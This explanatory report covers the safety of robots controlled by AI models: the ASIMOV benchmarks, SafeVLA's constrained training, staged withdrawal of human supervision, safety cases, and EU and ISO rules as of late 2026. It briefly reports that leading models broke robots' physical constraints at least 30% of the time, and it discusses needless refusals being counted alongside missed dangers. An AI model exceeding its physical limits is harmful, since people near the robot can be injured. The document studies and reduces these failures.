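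The researchers generated pictures of dangerous situations because collecting real ones would be difficult and risky. They started with ordinary images from cameras on robots and people's heads. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited the picture accordingly. The vision-language model then wrote instructions, some harmless and some not, and people voted on which were undesirable. Another part of the benchmark turns records of 338,265 injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023 into questions about everyday choices.

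The model under test must classify each instruction as undesirable or not. To help it, Sermanet and colleagues preceded the question with a "constitution", a list of rules that a model had generated from the images, such as "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person." A further process searched for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. Asimov's first law, for example, would forbid a robot to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. Amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%.

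That leaves nearly one judgement in six wrong. The questions concentrate on doubtful cases, so the error rate on ordinary household requests should be lower. The score also counts a needless refusal the same as a missed danger, although only the missed danger can injure someone. Correctly judging the instruction "pour the tea" also doesn't ensure that the arm will pour it steadily. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are not for deployments that require safety guarantees. They suggest having a physically separate "safety brain" check instructions before the robot's body receives them, but they did not build one.

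*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of developing accidents and questions about the limits of a particular robot. For example, a model might be given a photograph and a limit on how much the gripper can carry, and have to choose what to pick up. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated such constraints at least 30% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby.

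The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model in charge of a VLA. The reasoning model has to refuse unsafe requests from the VLA, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person when it is unsure. This is closer to how a robot works than a quiz about pictures. However, asking a person only helps if someone is available, and the reasoning model may share the VLA's cameras.

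### Training a policy to avoid violations

A policy that rarely does anything dangerous gives the filter less to correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one by constrained reinforcement learning, which limits harm separately instead of mixing it into the reward. The policy π has to

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost of safety violations over a run, and b is the limit. The training procedure converts this into a single objective to minimise:

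−J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − b).

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a violation. Training raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it once the policy is safely below the limit. In comparisons, adjusting λ this way gave more successful runs than keeping it fixed, at the same level of safety.

A simulated robot searched for objects and picked them up in 150,000 generated homes. The researchers included places where robots tend to cause harm, such as tight corners, groups of fragile things, a knife balanced on an edge and live stoves. When they trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without these hazards, it committed nearly three times as many safety violations in the search task.

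The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning only to improve task success. Costs are averages per run.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, SafeVLA with changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 | 15.3 |

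The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84% with no loss of success. When a task was impossible, SafeVLA averaged a cost of 2.2, while FLaRe kept bumping into things and averaged 71.7. This difference matters for a robot working alone, because it will sometimes get a job it can't do and nobody will be there to stop it.

The evidence from real robots is thin. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy avoided obstacles on a physical robot in one pick-up task, but separate software first converted the camera images into object positions. The test therefore did not show that the policy behaves safely when it works directly from real images.

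### Why fewer violations on average is not a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's limit on safety violations at 20% of FLaRe's level, which allowed an average of about 2.3 per run on the search task. A policy can meet that limit with two or three light bumps in every run, or with 99 perfect runs and one with 230 violations. A scraped table leg also counts the same as a falling knife.

The average holds only for scenes like those in training. Changing the colours of the simulated homes raised the search cost to 3.1, above the limit the policy was trained to stay under. In the hardest task, the average cost in the recoloured scenes was 15.3, so at least some runs must have had a cost above 10, although Zhang and colleagues say that SafeVLA eliminated such runs.

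If 1,000 robots each committed one violation a day, an 84% reduction would still leave 160 a day. Most might be harmless, but the reduction doesn't limit how severe the worst could be. A correctly working filter limits severity, but only for the hazard it measures.

Later methods try to bring the two approaches closer together. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict the violations that a sequence of actions would cause, so the policy can learn from simulated accidents instead of real ones. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate the region of situations from which the robot can still avoid danger. The policy pursues its task inside that region and focuses on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. But the network learned the region's boundary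 from a vision-language model's safety scores, so if that model misses a hazard, the policy may treat the hazard as safe.

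## Deciding when to withdraw the supervisor

A safety filter or a force limit can prevent some injuries without human help, but the company that runs a robot still has to decide when its staff can stop watching. A careful company withdraws them in stages, and decides beforehand what evidence each stage requires and under what conditions staff would resume supervision.

Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a similar sequence. Ando separates evidence that a robot can do a task from evidence that a company can install, rescue and update it at a particular site. Benchmarks mostly supply the first kind of evidence, and the second has to come from a pilot at one site, a move to another, a model update and continuous auditing. Ando suggests testing this proposal by checking whether robots with better early evidence later need fewer interventions.

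### Four stages

| Stage | Limits on place and task | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The policy computes commands, but something else controls the robot | the site and task planned for later | engineers can explain every command that would have broken a limit | a new camera position or kind of object restarts the count |
| 2. The robot acts with a person at hand | reduced speed, one task, trained staff nearby | enough runs to support the claimed failure rate, and safeguards that work without the person | a safeguard fails |
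| 3. The person helps remotely | no hazard that requires a fast human reaction | tests of lost connections and simultaneous calls, and few failures without a call | a dangerous failure without a call, or calls above a set level |
| 4. Nobody watches routinely | approved tasks and hours only | regular checks of recordings and finished work, for as long as the robot runs | a near miss, or a change of policy, room, objects or people |

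In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the new policy receives live camera images while a remote operator or an older policy moves the arm. Engineers look for commands from the new policy that the safety filter would have blocked. Shadow mode cannot reveal compounding error. If the new policy would have missed the towel by two centimetres, the other controller still makes the grasp, and the next image shows a towel in the gripper.

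In the second stage, the operator standing by makes the robot's safety record look better than it is. Suppose the operator stops the arm five times in 1,000 hours and nobody gets hurt. Before withdrawing the operator, engineers have to work out what would have happened without each stop, for instance by repeating the situation with a dummy. If they can't tell, they should count that stop as an injury.

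Moving the operator out of the room removes a safeguard as well as on-site help. If a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1 m/s approach each other from one metre apart, they collide in 0.38 seconds. The delay on Waymo's overseas connections alone would take up 0.25 seconds of that. A remote operator can free a tangled towel but can't prevent this collision, so automatic safeguards against it have to be in place before the third stage begins.

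Once nobody is watching the robot, a company needs a rule for detecting when its performance has declined. If the robot normally averages four calls for help per shift and the calls are independent, ten or more will occur by chance in about one shift in 123. If the average doubles to eight, ten or more will occur in 28% of shifts, so a limit of ten will detect the change after about four shifts on average. A single dangerous failure should be enough to return the robot to supervision, regardless of how often it calls for help.

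High task success should not make up for missing safety evidence. Ando therefore treats safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the site's limits as gates. A simple version of the rule is

Ψ = ∏ I(s_g ≥ θ_g) × Σ wⱼsⱼ,

where s_g is the evidence score for gate g, θ_g is the minimum it needs, and I is 1 if the score reaches that minimum and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the scores sⱼ for everything else, each with a weight wⱼ. A robot that folds 99.9% of towels but cannot return to its previous software after a bad update might fail the update gate, and its total would then be zero.

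The limits on place must cover the physical space, the way people work there and what the model can recognise. Ando calls this a site envelope. A towel-folding robot in its usual corner can still be outside its envelope because the support team has gone home or someone has left a coat on the pile of towels.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It starts with one broad claim, such as "this robot will not seriously injure anyone while folding towels in this room". The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a person can check, such as a braking test.

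The usual model for a safety argument about autonomous machines is UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written principally by Philip Koopman and mainly concerned with vehicles that have no human driver. It lists the topics the argument has to cover, including sensor faults, maintenance and foreseeable misuse, and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular sensor. Developers also attach measurable indicators to their claims, each with a threshold. If a developer claims that the arm always stops for people, one failure to stop makes the claim false, even if the person steps back in time. The developer then has to repair the design or the argument without waiting for an injury.

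A safety case can also become paperwork in support of a decision that managers have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, and that the people involved had widely assumed an aircraft type with 30 years of service was safe anyway. If a robot handled towels for a year without an accident, people could make the same assumption about it. One precaution is to write down, before the tests begin, what would prove each claim false.

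### What survives an update

Tests of a scanner, a brake or a force limit remain valid after a model update if the new software cannot affect them and the assumptions behind them still hold. For example, if an update raises the arm's top speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s and the brakes stay the same, the separation distance from the earlier example grows from 0.89 to 1.37 m. The old scanner setting is then no longer safe, even though the scanner itself has not changed. If a separate controller caps the arm at 1 m/s, the setting remains valid.

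Success rates and call rates measured on the old policy don't carry over to a new one, so the count of attempts starts again. Engineers can first run the new policy on stored images of difficult moments. This is shadow mode on recorded data, so it can't reveal compounding error either, and the robot still needs real attempts. At 40 towels an hour, the 3,000 attempts in the rule-of-three example take one robot just over nine eight-hour shifts, or ten robots about one shift.

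Ando's definition of an update also includes changes to a prompt, a map, a library of skills or a safety monitor. This matters for a robot whose model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier could change the robot's behaviour without the owner installing anything. The contract should therefore give the owner the right to refuse a new version, or at least to know when the version changes.

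A policy that learns every night never has a fixed version to test. A company can still make a case for it in several ways:

- The robot records data continuously, but the policy changes only at scheduled releases. Engineers test each release as they would any other update.
- The safety case assumes that the policy may output any command at all, and relies on separate safeguards that do not learn. Learning can then change how well the robot folds but not how hard it can hit someone. A policy that learned to leave towels on a heater would still be dangerous.
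- An assessor approves the process of change in advance, including the kinds of change allowed and the tests that each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical devices that use AI, under what it calls predetermined change control plans.

Few companies could rely on the last approach alone for a robot near people, because the test designers would have to anticipate what the policy might learn, and the failures that matter most are the ones they don't anticipate.

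### Where the rules stand in late 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Status or date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | industrial robots and the places where they work | published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | industrial robots that have to balance | committee draft in June 2026 |
| Revised ISO 13482 | service robots outside industry | unpublished draft in April 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | compensation for harm from defective products | products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
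| EU Machinery Regulation | machines sold or put into service in the EU | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | listed uses, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028, with a separate route for machinery |

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. According to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, published on the anonymous website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed an earlier document on robots that work beside people and now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. The new wording is sensible because a robot arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

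According to MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, the proposal for the new standard, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industry. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill that gap, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls throughout. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. For a humanoid in a shop or a home, the relevant standard is ISO 13482, which covers service robots. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still a draft.

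European machinery law has so far been written for machines that somebody drives or operates. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) reproduces the European Commission's reasons for replacing that law. It had no requirements for autonomous machines, and the Commission was also concerned that software updates could change a machine's behaviour after sale and that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess machine learning before sale.

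The replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), allows a machine to learn within bounds. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must allow safety-related decisions to be recorded and the records kept for one year, while logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years. The design should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so relying on someone to watch an uneventful screen all day conflicts with the regulation.

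According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must carry out the conformity assessment for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This applies to a learned system that detects people and stops the arm, but not to a policy that only folds towels. A conventional laser scanner is on a different list, and its manufacturer can often do the assessment itself by following recognised standards. Manufacturers therefore have a regulatory reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep machine learning out of their safeguards.

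Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Most models stop learning before they are sold, and a frozen network does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours an interpretation based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from a broad definition. The Commission's official guide was supposed to help, though such guides are not legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by 11 November experts had endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide, but the one on AI safety functions still lacked approval.

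The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, exempts machinery from most of the Act's high-risk duties. It obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The existing safety requirements apply in full until the new ones take effect.

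The amendment also redefines which AI counts as a safety component. A system used solely for automation or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. Whether a towel-folding policy counts could therefore depend on whether separate safeguards make its failures harmless.

### Who answers for harm

If a robot injures someone while a person is nominally in charge, that person is the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its maker at the expense of the nearest operator, who may have had very little control. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where operators had to interpret confusing instruments as an automated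 system failed.

The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her account. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she had been looking at her phone, and an operator who does that can deserve some of the blame and still take some that belongs to the company.

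Experiments give Elish's argument qualified support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes under shared control. When only one party made a mistake, participants put more blame on that party, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. By contrast, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020) that when a conversation with AI-suggested replies went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given to the other person. So people do not always blame the human, but a robot's supervisor is in a situation closer to the one Awad studied.

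Another reply to Elish is that civil law can compensate a victim without finding an individual at fault. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product. A court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. A contributing mistake by a third party, such as an outside remote operator, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

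The directive covers only compensation, so an employer can still dismiss the operator and a prosecutor can still charge them. A company can make this fairer by recording, before the robot starts work, which hazards each person is supposed to prevent, and checking that they would have enough warning and the authority to stop the robot. The designer should be responsible for any hazard that leaves a person 0.38 seconds to respond.

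### A towel-folding robot changes rooms

Suppose a hotel in the EU has a fixed robot arm that folds 40 towels an hour in a locked room. Opening the door cuts the arm's power. After six months and about 40,000 towels, nobody watches it routinely, and it signals for help about four times a shift. The hotel now wants to move it into the main laundry, where six employees sort linen.

Most of the evidence about the robot's folding still applies at a new site, subject to a check under the new lighting, but the injury record does not, because the arm never moved with anyone in reach at the old site.

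The hotel's engineers replace the door switch with a laser scanner that stops the arm when anyone comes within a metre, and they limit the arm's force. If the manufacturer did not foresee this use, the change could be a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, because it creates a new hazard and requires protective devices that alter the safety control system. The hotel would then take on a manufacturer's legal duties, so it first asks the manufacturer to approve the new layout.

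For two weeks, the policy runs in shadow mode with the arm switched off, while the scanner logs each time someone comes close. It records 30 approaches an hour. If each one stopped the robot for 20 seconds, it would lose ten minutes of every hour, and frustrated staff might be tempted to disable the scanner. The engineers turn the table towards a wall, which cuts the approaches to six an hour and the lost time to two minutes.

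The arm then starts work at half speed with an employee beside it. Engineers push a dummy towards the arm 300 times, and the scanner detects the dummy every time. By the rule of three, the scanner could still miss up to 1% of approaches. At 48 approaches a shift, it could miss up to about one person every two shifts, so the tests alone cannot justify removing the employee. The safety case also needs the scanner manufacturer's certified failure rate and measurements showing that the arm cannot injure anyone it touches, including someone who has bent down to pick up a towel.

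In the third week, a colleague leans over the table from the side, where a linen cart blocks the scanner's view. The arm keeps moving, and she steps back before it touches her. The claim that the arm stops for everyone is therefore false. The hotel switches it off, adds a second scanner, marks a place for the cart and repeats the dummy tests from every side before restarting the arm.

Two months later, a remote support team takes over the employee's job. The team can talk staff through untangling a towel or steer the gripper slowly, but it cannot override the scanners. In the hotel's written list of responsibilities, the team is responsible for answering calls within five minutes, but not for preventing collisions. The hotel is responsible for keeping the cart in its place, and the manufacturer for the arm and the force limit.

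The hotel stops routine monitoring of the robot only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the laundry is locked and a door switch is again set to cut the power. During the day, the support team watches the robot on its screens because the linen, the carts and the people around it change too often for last month's evidence to still apply.
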